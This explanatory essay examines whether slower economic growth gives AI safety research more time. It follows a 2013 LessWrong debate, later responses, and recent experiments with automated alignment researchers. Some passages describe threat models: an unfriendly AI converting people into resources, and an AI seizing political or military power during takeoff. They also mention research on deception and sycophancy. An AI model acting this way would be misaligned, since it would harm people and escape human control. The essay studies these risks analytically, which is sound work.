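# Would slower economic growth make AI safer? The argument, the evidence and the jokes

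## What is the argument that slower growth makes AI safer?

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One argument holds that if the world economy grew more slowly, they would have more years to work out how to make a very powerful AI safe before somebody built an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, made this argument on 12 June 2013 in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. He framed it as a question and wrote that he wished the answer were otherwise.

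### The terms of the debate

Yudkowsky's post calls a very capable AI that shares human values "friendly AI", or FAI, and one that does not "unfriendly AI", or UFAI. Researchers now mostly speak of "alignment", and alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report by Yudkowsky also from 2013, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to collect matter and energy, and people are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

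Yudkowsky also explained in the report why he expected one early machine to matter so much. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If it happened quickly, people would have little chance to notice and correct a mistake, and the preferences of the first AI to go through it could determine most of what happened afterwards. This creates two design problems. The first is to build an AI whose preferences stay fixed while it rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky called stable self-improvement. The second is to give the AI human values, which is hard because, in his view, they are too complicated to compress into an instruction like "just make humans happy".

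In this literature, a "timeline" is the number of years until AI of a given capability exists. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it may be gradual or abrupt whether it begins soon or late. Yudkowsky's timeline worried him because he thought an abrupt takeoff, which LessWrong users called "FOOM", was likely. If takeoff leaves no time to fix problems, researchers must finish the safety work before it starts.

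"Growth" here means growth in real GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's figures for world growth as 3.5% in 2025, 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with advanced economies at only 1.7% in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) attributes the unevenness to the opposing effects of war and a technology upswing that includes AI. The mood was gloomier in 2013, when rich countries were still recovering from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In a short book published in 2011, the economist Tyler Cowen had argued that a much longer slowdown lay behind that recession, because the easy sources of growth had run out and innovation had slackened. Cowen called this the "Great Stagnation", and Yudkowsky adopted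 the phrase.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's argument starts from his "main-line projection" that whether the future goes well depends essentially on whether somebody builds friendly AI before somebody builds unfriendly AI. Only the order matters, so friendly AI in 2090 would be soon enough if unfriendly AI would otherwise have come in 2091, but 2036 would be too late if unfriendly AI came in 2035. Growth can therefore affect the outcome only by helping one kind of work more than the other.

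The argument's next premise is that safety research is harder to divide among many people than ordinary AI research, because more of its steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The number of steps that must be done in sequence, however many people work on a problem, is its "serial depth". Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failing to get friendly AI was the serial depth of the research needed for a good enough theory of stable self-improvement, with the transfer of human values as a possible second cause. He expected the work to be "mathier and more insight-based" than ordinary AI research. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher who replied to him in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, restated the premise, saying that safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another. The post offers a judgement on this empirical question but no data.

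By contrast, it seemed to Yudkowsky that people could cobble together unfriendly AI from many pieces. Many teams can try different things at once, and only one has to succeed. He added that unfriendly AI probably gains more from brute computing power. One commenter found this puzzling, since the two kinds of AI might use nearly the same methods and differ only in their goals. Another commenter offered an explanation. To know that an AI will keep the values they gave it, its makers have to understand the whole system, which favours fairly clean and simple designs. A tangle of parts that nobody understands may still perform well with enough processing power, but nobody can predict what it will do. More computing power therefore helps builders who don't care about proof of safety much more than those who do, because it makes these tangled designs usable.

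In this argument, faster economic growth leaves less time for safety research. A richer world has more AI researchers, more computers and more money for both, so AI work accumulates faster and unfriendly AI arrives sooner. Safety research does not speed up as much, because its insights have to come one after another. Yudkowsky wrote that growth "speeds up time", and that he would rather live in a world where the default date for unfriendly AI was 2055 instead of 2035.

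Suppose, for example, that friendly AI requires thirty discoveries, each of which takes a year of thought and depends on the one before. Researchers who start in 2013 will finish in 2043. If unfriendly AI arrives in 2035, they will be eight discoveries short, and hiring more people would not have helped. If it arrives in 2055, the same work will be done with twelve years to spare.

The argument works only if the serial part of safety research depends more on how much time passes than on the size of the economy, so that a decade of slow growth still allows about ten years' worth of thinking. If slower growth delayed the thirty discoveries in the same proportion as everything else, everything would still arrive in the same order, and the world would reach the same outcome later. A commenter made this objection to Yudkowsky at the time.

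Yudkowsky asked whether a world with real GDP growth of 1% a year has a better chance of getting friendly AI first than a world with 4%. He answered that it does, because it has more time and more "serial depth" in the thinking done in that time. A commenter worked out that production doubles in about 70 years at 1% and in about 18 years at 4%. Over the 22 years from 2013 to 2035, the slower economy grows by about a quarter, while the faster one reaches nearly two and a half times its starting size. Yudkowsky did not calculate how far growth would have to fall to move the deadline from 2035 to 2055, so the twenty-year delay is something he wished for rather than an estimate of stagnation's effect.

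(He called the two worlds "Everett branches", after the parallel histories of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some readers complained that this confuses physics with ordinary uncertainty. Nothing in the argument turns on it, and "possible worlds" does just as well.)

He tried to head off several replies in the post. Growth gives charitable people more money to spend on friendly AI, but it also gives more money to the AI field as a whole, most of which he thought was pushing towards unfriendly AI. A richer world might sooner find ways to raise human intelligence, and smarter people might solve the safety problem, but the same general scientific progress would also bring unfriendly AI closer. Growth might produce more geniuses, but some of them would work on unfriendly AI. In each case, he wrote, the mistake is to pick out one good effect of growth and forget that growth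 also leaves less time to solve the problem. A defender of growth therefore has to show that a benefit outweighs the lost time, which may still be possible.

### What Yudkowsky did and did not claim

Yudkowsky generally favored economic growth. He wrote that he had grown up assuming that growth was a huge part of human welfare, perhaps most of the difference between the 21st century and the Middle Ages, and that campaigners for "sustainable growth" were refusing to think in numbers. He still thought "growth is good" was an excellent first approximation for any future of steady technological progress. He doubted it only for a future that depends on which kind of AI comes first.

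He also did not propose trying to slow the economy. In a note added to the post, he ruled this out as a priority for effective altruists, people who try to use their money and careers where they will do the most good. He wrote that deliberate attempts to slow world growth would probably have very small effects, and that many would be risky. He was asking the narrower question of whether "a good and virtuous person" should avoid chances to speed up growth or seize them.

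Yudkowsky had ideas for raising a country's growth rate, such as a road network used only by robotic electric cars, and had thought of collecting them in a post called "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He thought the chance that his writing would bring any of them about was tiny, but he still felt inhibited from trying something that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded. For other effective altruists working directly to raise growth, the same doubt applied to their main project.

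In the comments he limited the claim further. When someone suggested that making a great deal of money would help friendly AI more than the resulting growth would hurt it, Yudkowsky agreed, at least for founders who give away a noticeable share of their earnings and whose companies are not among the very largest. Such founders add very little to world growth, but their donations can make a real difference to a small research field. Another reader objected that a world stuck for ever with Roman technology would also avoid unfriendly AI, but would not be a good world. Yudkowsky replied that implausible extremes are a poor way to argue in either direction, since at the opposite extreme, suddenly having unlimited computing power would kill everyone within hours. His claim was about moderate differences in growth in a world already on its way to advanced AI. He meant the question seriously, though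 the post includes a half-joke about investing on the assumption of permanent stagnation.

### Three things that "slower" can mean

"Slower is safer" is a handy but misleading slogan for this argument, because people also use it for two other ideas. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 about a slower economy, meaning lower growth in real GDP. Other people mean slower progress in AI, so that a given capability arrives later however fast the economy grows. Still others mean a more gradual takeoff once AI gets near the human level. A person can consistently want any one of these without wanting the others.

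Yudkowsky distinguished economic growth from AI progress. A reader asked him whether it would help if Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, slowed until computing improved by only 4% or 5% a year, in step with the economy. Yudkowsky thought such a world would have a much higher chance of survival, because its researchers would have weaker machines and would need better algorithms. He recalled his relief when the trend in the serial speed of processors broke down, and he was far more confident that this was good news than that the Great Stagnation was. He also noted that if fewer resources went into AI specifically, work on unfriendly AI would shrink while the rest of the economy kept growing.

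That last case is a targeted slowdown, which affects only frontier AI development. A neutral slowdown affects AI research, safety research and everything else in the same proportion. A recession may be neither, since it may hit some kinds of research much harder than others. A weak economy is at best an indirect way to slow AI, and anyone who relies on it has to show that it does slow AI.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines the speed of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, as the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy notes. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These durations don't depend on when takeoff begins, so a fast takeoff could still follow a century of stagnation.

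The term "slow takeoff" can mislead, because it can describe very fast economic growth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World GDP now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which would be unprecedented in modern times and much faster than in Yudkowsky's 1% world.

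GDP is also an unreliable guide to which kind of takeoff is under way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff could come with fast growth, and a fast takeoff with slow growth. Speeding up a whole economy may take years, because firms have to design and test products and build factories. An AI, or a group of people using one, might seize political or military power before then, while growth still looked ordinary.

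The difference matters in practice because many at OpenAI, an influential developer, favour a slow takeoff that starts soon, whereas Yudkowsky wanted twenty more years before takeoff. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's strategy for building AI systems generally smarter than humans, says that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". The text on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, is titled *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* and adds that many at the company consider short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. They think developers may find it easier to coordinate if AI comes soon. They also expect a gentler takeoff, because less unused computing power, or "overhang", will have built up for a new system to exploit all at once.

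## Does alignment research need extra years more than AI research does?

Yudkowsky's argument for slow growth works only if safety research is more serial than ordinary AI research. Several people who replied to him doubted this premise or the conclusion he drew from it.

### How a serial project loses a race

Suppose one project has ten steps, each of which takes one researcher a year and needs the result of the step before. Another has a hundred steps, which also take one researcher a year each but can all be done at the same time. With ten researchers on each project, both take ten years, although only one person at a time can work on the first. A richer economy pays for twenty researchers on each, so the hundred-step project takes five years, while the ten-step project still takes ten. In a poorer economy with only five researchers on each, the hundred-step project takes twenty years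 and the ten-step project takes ten. If the ten steps lead to a safe AI and the hundred to an unsafe one, the safe AI arrives five years after the unsafe one in the richer economy and ten years before it in the poorer one.

Real projects mix the two. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and extra staff cannot shorten any of them. If the AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the same change gets all 900 parallel years done. Soares picked the numbers to make the point, and he says his real view is more complicated.

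Soares expects some of the work to take long serial stretches because theory has developed that way in the past. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong thread that starts from his post, quotes his description of research that requires that "some researcher retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He also thinks that fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts. Replacing them then takes a new generation that knows the old framework well but is young enough to drop it. If a field needs three such generations, no amount of funding will fit them into five years. He thinks work closer to observing how existing systems behave is easier to do in parallel, because many people can observe at once.

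So far, this covers only the safety half of the comparison. One reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building unaligned AI. If that also depends on a few long chains of sequential work, people who speed up the parallel parts hardly bring the date forward. In 2013, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post had raised a related doubt, being more confident that progress in computer chips was serial than that safety research was. The commenter reasoned that chip research had all the money it could use and had probably exhausted the gains from adding people to work in parallel, while safety research was still short of money and had not. Yudkowsky answered that the contrast between deep safety research and the sheer volume of AI research would matter even if chips improved at a constant rate.

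AI research has serial limits too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens when AI takes over research and development, but with a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. The result depends on how fast new technology raises the ceiling. If it rises at least as quickly as the inputs, the usual forecast of explosive progress holds. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, explosive progress still happens, but later. In the remaining case, the ceiling rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. So defenders of the serial premise can't assume that AI development speeds up freely with money and staff.

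Another of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected that researchers tend to see their own work as serial and other people's as easy to divide. The commenter proposed asking researchers whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months or one working for a year, then what they would choose for someone in a different field, and why the answers differ. Yudkowsky worked on safety theory, so this bias would have pushed him towards his own premise.

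### Five claims, or one?

Paul Christiano doubted that the argument mattered at all, because too many things had to be true for it to work. He counted five:

1. The most important influence on future welfare is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant AI work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether a suitable theory of goal stability is in place.
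4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to economic activity this year has a non-negligible effect on how parallel the relevant AI work is.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of these more than an even chance. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 3% of the time, and he put the probability below 1%. He guessed that, if the story were true, each year of 1% higher productivity might make the future 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by a 1% chance that the story is true gives an expected harm of 0.00002%, which he called ridiculously tiny. He expected growth's other effects, such as those on war and education, to far outweigh it.

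Yudkowsky replied that this was an "unpacking fallacy", in which anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough things that have to happen first. He said he could write such a list for the moon landing, but some items would turn out to have been unnecessary, and the list would leave out other ways the landing could have happened.

Another LessWrong user then spent a few hours looking for it in the psychological literature and found a slightly different effect. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler reported that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same. Spelling out the alternatives raised people's estimates, whereas Yudkowsky had complained that spelling out the requirements lowers them. Another commenter pointed out that the experiments show that people are inconsistent,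 but not which wording gets the better answer.

Yudkowsky also gave his own odds for the five claims. He put the first at 5:1 or 10:1 in favour. The second seemed irrelevant to him, since even eighty years might not be enough. He objected to counting the third and fourth separately, and merged them into the hypothesis that friendly AI involves problems that need insight, which are harder to divide among researchers than work on the many cobbled-together designs that might produce an unfriendly AI. He gave this odds of between 2:1 and 4:1, or 67% to 80%. He put the fifth at 10:1 or better, because a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers. Multiplied together, these come to between 50% and 66%, compared with Christiano's 1%. Yudkowsky agreed that the serial hypothesis was the main weak point, but he thought there was an even weaker case for the opposite hypothesis, that safety work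 is *easier* to divide than AI work.

Christiano answered that the argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong, and that a step could be wrong in many ways. There might be two random approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well, or there might be many approaches, and people have to work out in advance which are good. In most such cases, he wrote, parallel work does no harm, and in some it helps. He compared AI to a dam that is safe only if engineers understand the theory before they build it. Nobody would conclude that hiring more engineers is dangerous because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build a dam. But the comparison fits AI rather badly. Developers train large neural networks without a full theory of how the finished systems work, so they could stumble on something that works.

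The two men were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky asked whether growth's effect is good or bad, and Christiano asked whether it is big enough to notice. Christiano's five claims cannot refute the serial premise, because multiplying a harm by a small probability makes it smaller but does not turn it into a benefit. If his claims are right, though, the premise hardly matters, and the answer depends on growth's other effects. Both men estimated the odds by judgement, without measuring anything.

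Christiano's 2013 doubt about the fifth claim is less convincing now. He imagined a million extra knowledge workers arriving for one year and then leaving. They would make the relevant AI work more parallel only if much of it happened that year, which he thought unlikely. In 2026 companies are training highly capable systems, and AI agents do some of the research, so a boost to the economy would affect the relevant work much more directly.

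### More researchers, or more from each researcher?

Katja Grace granted all Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought faster growth would make AI safer. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person produces more. She saw no obvious reason for the number of AI researchers at any one time to change much. Each would get more done before retiring.

Suppose a theory takes 1,000 units of work and a researcher manages 50 in a career. Twenty people then have to contribute, each learning what the others know before adding to it. If growth doubles what a researcher can do, ten people are enough, and the work changes hands half as often. This helps any project that suffers from being split up, so on Grace's account growth helps safety research more than ordinary AI research. Yudkowsky had written that growth speeds up time. Grace thought it was more like slowing time down, because inventions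 such as robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids give researchers more hours for research each day.

Christiano thought this was right if one accepted the rest of the argument, and in the comments on Yudkowsky's post he separated two meanings of "parallel". Work can be parallel in time, with many people doing it at once. It can also be parallel across people, with each person doing only a small share, whether or not they work at the same time. If twenty researchers work one after another, their work is parallel across people but not in time. Higher productivity leaves the number of people working at once about the same but gives each person a larger share of the project, so it has little effect on the first kind of parallelism and reduces the second. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky could be right only if insight-heavy research suffered several times more from being done simultaneously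 than from being divided among many people. He accepted that growth would also draw some people into AI from other work, but expected that effect to be small. Yudkowsky wondered whether they were "wildly at skew angles".

Grace's reversal depends on growth speeding up thinking, the slow part of the research. She acknowledged that growth might speed up most activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she didn't think this was obvious, and said it would be a different argument from the one about parallel work. She also assumed that a richer economy would get more from each researcher without hiring many more of them. Yudkowsky assumed the reverse. If growth increases both the number of researchers and what each one produces, as seems likely, whether it makes AI safer or less safe depends on which increase is larger, and nobody in the exchange estimated that.

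Christiano's later view was close to neutral. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, another LessWrong thread, quotes an 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which Robert Wiblin asked him about speeding up all AI progress, both safety and capabilities, by 20%. Christiano said that for alignment this would mostly bring everything forward. He thought the net effect might be slightly good or slightly bad, depending on things that are hard to reason about, such as how much computing hardware would be available.

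### Ways to share out serial work

Research communities have some control over how serial their work is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who commented on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that institutions such as peer review already make naturally serial work more parallel. Once a referee has checked a proof, for instance, several groups can build on it at once without repeating the check. Cotton-Barratt wrote that such institutions had let mathematicians explore new areas pretty quickly and that more such institutions were appearing. He concluded that additional work on friendly AI would be only slightly less effective than it first seems.

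Yudkowsky would consider trusting a government with a secret project like the wartime Manhattan Project, with thousands of researchers, if it had a record of good judgement and understood the danger. This might not remove the serial depth, he wrote, but it would let more of the safety work go on in parallel without leaking results that others could use to build unfriendly AI. He usually regarded such a project as politically impossible. Still, his account implies that safety research stayed small and undivided partly because of secrecy, which is unrelated to the order of the steps.

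A shortage of suitable people can look like a need to solve problems in sequence. Wei Dai, another commenter, suspected that transferring human values would be harder than stable self-improvement because it is a more philosophical problem. He wrote that the world has plenty of technical talent that a safety project could eventually recruit, but much less untapped philosophical talent. More money wouldn't much help a project that lacks philosophical talent, even if people could in principle work on all its problems at once.

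Soares's critics argued that engineering work seems to divide well among many people, since technology advances quickly in wartime. One reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Once somebody had found a framework, many engineers could work in parallel on implementing it and improving the results on established measures. If that is right, safety work should be easy to divide where good measures exist and hard to divide elsewhere. Experiments with AI agents now provide some evidence on both cases.

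### What automated researchers can do

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and a laboratory can run as many copies as it can pay for. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of the company's Claude model worked in parallel on a training problem. A score of 1.0 meant a method did as well as training a model on the correct answers. The human-tuned baseline scored 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. A single agent would need more than a month to work that many hours.

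Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems. The problems were ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request so that a model complies). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. They tried to raise scores on three to five tests at once, and the evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

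The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, and on average the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, in numbers people can't match.

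How the agents worked together bears more directly on the serial premise. They posted results to a shared forum, where they could see what others had tried and extend their code. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. Each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Cotton-Barratt's point that the right institution lets people build on one another's work in parallel. Each agent also starts every round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried, so the work changes hands constantly. Grace worried about such handovers, but the forum may make up for them.

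These projects also had a serial part, with scores rising from round to round as later methods built on earlier ones. But for these ten failures each step took about half an hour of training, while a step in the mountain-lair kind of research takes years. Serial steps delay a field only in proportion to how long each one takes.

That may not last. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. This is close to Yudkowsky's premise, except that the delay comes from waiting for experiments rather than insights. Agents also need a measure to improve, and they have none for a failure that is unknown or too rare to have a test.

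Working out what to research is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good safety proposal from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five. Four researchers judged each set, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

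The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, two of the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

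A laboratory gains less from more agents if they can't tell which projects are worth doing. People then have to choose, and a bad choice at the start can waste all the work that follows. A shortage of good judges is different from serial depth, though, because ten experts can read ten proposals at the same time. *TASTE* shows that AI cannot yet replace those experts, but it doesn't establish whether the work they choose has to be done in order.

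This weakness is not clearly specific to safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the problems and methods that AI agents choose with those that human researchers later pursue. Some of the agents' proposals matched nothing in the later human work. Experts who judged these proposals blind thought them less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the agents had failed to anticipate, which suggests that the agents did not merely have different interests. If poor judgement holds back automated research in every field, it does not support Yudkowsky's argument, which requires safety research to be at a greater disadvantage than AI research.

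Safety research might even gain more from cheap AI labour than capabilities research does. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a world in which AI can contribute to many areas of AI research by 2030, and safety researchers solve the key safety problems that year. The extra labour makes little difference to capabilities at first, because progress there still depends mostly on huge increases in computing power. AI can't greatly speed up capabilities research until 2032. In that world a slower economy would help safety mainly by holding back the supply of computing power, and extra years of human thought would matter much less.

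## How many years would slower growth buy, and would safety work catch up?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that the world does 10 units of unsafe AI work and 1 unit of safe AI work a year. In a stagnant economy, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. Dai estimated that it would arrive after about 35 years if the economy and both kinds of work grew by 5% a year. His version of the argument requires only that safe AI takes more work and that less of that work gets done each year, even if safety research has no more serial depth than other AI research.

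### What a point of growth is worth in years

The wait at other growth rates follows from a short calculation. Call the growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, so that 4% is 0.04. If growth compounds continuously, AI work after *t* years proceeds at 10*e*^(*gt*) units a year, where *e* is about 2.718. Adding this up over *T* years gives a total of 10(*e*^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Unsafe AI arrives when the total reaches 1,000, which happens when

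*T* = ln(1 + 100*g*) / *g*

The 100 in the formula is the number of years the job would take at today's pace. The formula gives 69 years at 1% growth, 40 at 4% and 36 at 5%. The 1% world that Yudkowsky preferred therefore has 29 more years than the 4% world. Cutting growth by one percentage point adds about four years when growth starts at 5%, but 31 years when it starts at 1%.

Yudkowsky didn't say how far growth would have to fall to move the deadline from 2035 to 2055, but the same method gives a rough answer. Suppose that AI work keeps pace with the economy and that unfriendly AI arrives in 2035 if growth is 4%. The world would then do in 22 years the AI work that would take about 35 years at the 2013 pace. At 1% growth it would finish the same work in 2043, and at zero growth in 2048. To delay it until 2055, the economy would have to shrink by almost 1% a year for four decades. On these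 assumptions, stagnation would delay unfriendly AI by 8 to 13 years, well short of the twenty Yudkowsky wished for.

Slower growth delays unsafe AI much less if it is already close, because the lost growth has little time to add up. If unsafe AI is five years away at 3% growth, cutting growth to 2% delays it by about six weeks. Over short periods, the delay is roughly half the cut in growth multiplied by the square of the years remaining, so doubling the years remaining roughly quadruples the delay.

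### When safety work slows too

In Dai's example, safety work grows at the same rate as AI work, so there is always a tenth as much of it. When AI work reaches 1,000 units, safety work has reached only 100 of the 2,000 it needs. This is true whether growth is 5%, 1% or zero, so a neutral slowdown like this one only delays the result.

Slower growth even puts safe AI further behind when the delay is measured in years. At 4% growth, safe AI would be ready after 110 years, 70 years too late. At 1% growth, it would be ready after about 305 years, 235 years too late. The delay is longer because the slower economy takes more time to do the same amount of missing work.

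Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, considered an extreme case in which the economy slowed so much that both kinds of research stopped. They might then resume where they had left off once it recovered. A third commenter reasoned that the odds would improve if everyone except Yudkowsky slowed down, provided that he favoured safety work more than other people did. More generally, slower growth helps only if something useful to safety continues at its old speed.

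Dai valued the 100 years as time "for something to happen" that would change the odds. He did not expect safety researchers to finish their 2,000 units at the current pace. He accepted that growth might make such an event more likely in any given year, but doubted that this would make up for the shorter wait. If the chance were 2% a year, for illustration, the event would have about an 86% chance of happening within 100 years and a 51% chance within 36. For the faster economy to do as well, the yearly chance would have to be almost three times as high. The difference between 4% and 5% growth is much smaller, and a yearly chance about an eighth higher at 5% would close it.

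### Work that keeps to the calendar

If researchers did 1 unit of safety work a year regardless of economic growth, they would have done 40 units by the deadline with 4% growth, 69 with 1% and 100 with none. Slower growth helps here, but even 100 units is far less than safe AI would require.

Yudkowsky answered Dai that many of the likely reasons for "something to happen" centred on the rationalist and effective altruist movement, where most concern about AI risk then came from. He wrote that this movement was growing at a higher exponential rate than the economy. If its growth doesn't depend on the economy's, each extra year is worth more than the one before, because a larger movement is doing the safety work.

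Suppose safety work starts at 1 unit a year and grows at a rate *h* regardless of the economy. By the deadline, *T* years away, it adds up to (*e*^(*hT*) − 1)/*h*. The table uses an *h* of 15% and the deadlines from Dai's example. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a "unit" of safety work.

| Economic growth | Years until unsafe AI | Safety work done, if it grows with the economy | Safety work done, if it grows 15% a year regardless |
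|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | about 21.8 million |
| 1% | 69 | 100 | about 218,000 |
| 2% | 55 | 100 | about 25,200 |
| 3% | 46 | 100 | about 6,820 |
| 4% | 40 | 100 | about 2,780 |
| 5% | 36 | 100 | about 1,430 |

Safe AI needs 2,000 units, so it finishes first at 4% growth but second at 5%. At just under 4.5%, both projects finish after 38 years. The four extra years change the outcome because safety researchers do nearly half of all their work in that time.

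The assumption that the field keeps growing by 15% a year is unrealistic in the rows for slow growth. At that rate, 100 researchers would become about 42,000 after 40 years and more than three million after 69. Movements run out of recruits long before that, so the enormous totals at 1% and zero growth can't be used to judge how safe a stagnant world would be.

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky's reply was the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad. He added that the argument depends on the elasticity of a movement's growth rate, meaning the percentage by which that rate rises when the economy's growth rate rises by 1%. It is not enough for the movement to be growing faster than the economy. He expected the elasticity to be between zero and one, but was less sure that it was below one than that it was above zero, and he did not know how to measure it.

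Cotton-Barratt's range is wide enough to leave the answer open. Going from 4% growth to 5% raises the economy's growth rate by a quarter. With an elasticity of zero, safety work still grows by 15% a year and reaches 1,430 units by the earlier deadline. With an elasticity of one, his upper limit, it grows by 18.75% a year and reaches about 4,410, so the faster economy is better for safety than the slower one despite having four fewer years. The two economies come out level at an elasticity of roughly 0.6, when safety work grows by about 17.2% a year. Above that elasticity, the case for slow growth fails in this example.

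Dai and Yudkowsky both became less sure during the discussion that faster growth lowers the chance of safe AI. Yudkowsky answered "Yep" when another commenter asked whether the two had come to doubt it because others were disputing it.

### How fast the two fields have grown

The safety field has grown much faster than the economy. A rough count found about 400 full-time posts at AI safety organisations in 2022, 300 of them technical and the rest in areas such as policy. A second count found about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. That would be growth of 40% a year, but some of the increase comes from including organisations that the first count had missed. A curve fitted to the revised technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. This may be too low, because the fit assumes that each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which overstates the field's early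 size.

World output is growing by about 3% a year, so Yudkowsky's comparison was right, at least if the safety field stands in for the wider movement. But AI work has also grown faster than the economy, whereas Dai's example assumed the two would grow at the same pace. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or 41% a year, and one estimate is that the AI capabilities workforce is growing by 30% to 40% a year. Spending has risen faster still. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's is tripling each year.

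If AI work grows by 35% a year and safety work by 21%, unsafe AI arrives in Dai's example after about ten years. By then safety work has reached only 36 of its 2,000 units, compared with 100 when both grow together. For safety researchers to finish first, growth in AI work would have to fall from 35% to about 7%. A fall of one or two percentage points in GDP growth could do that only if AI investment reacted to it very strongly.

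Safety's current share of the work is also smaller than Dai imagined. Dai's ratio of one unit of safety work to ten of AI work would make safety about 9% of the total. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the leading companies' investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside their spending on making systems more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4%, though the 11,000 includes all employees, not just researchers.

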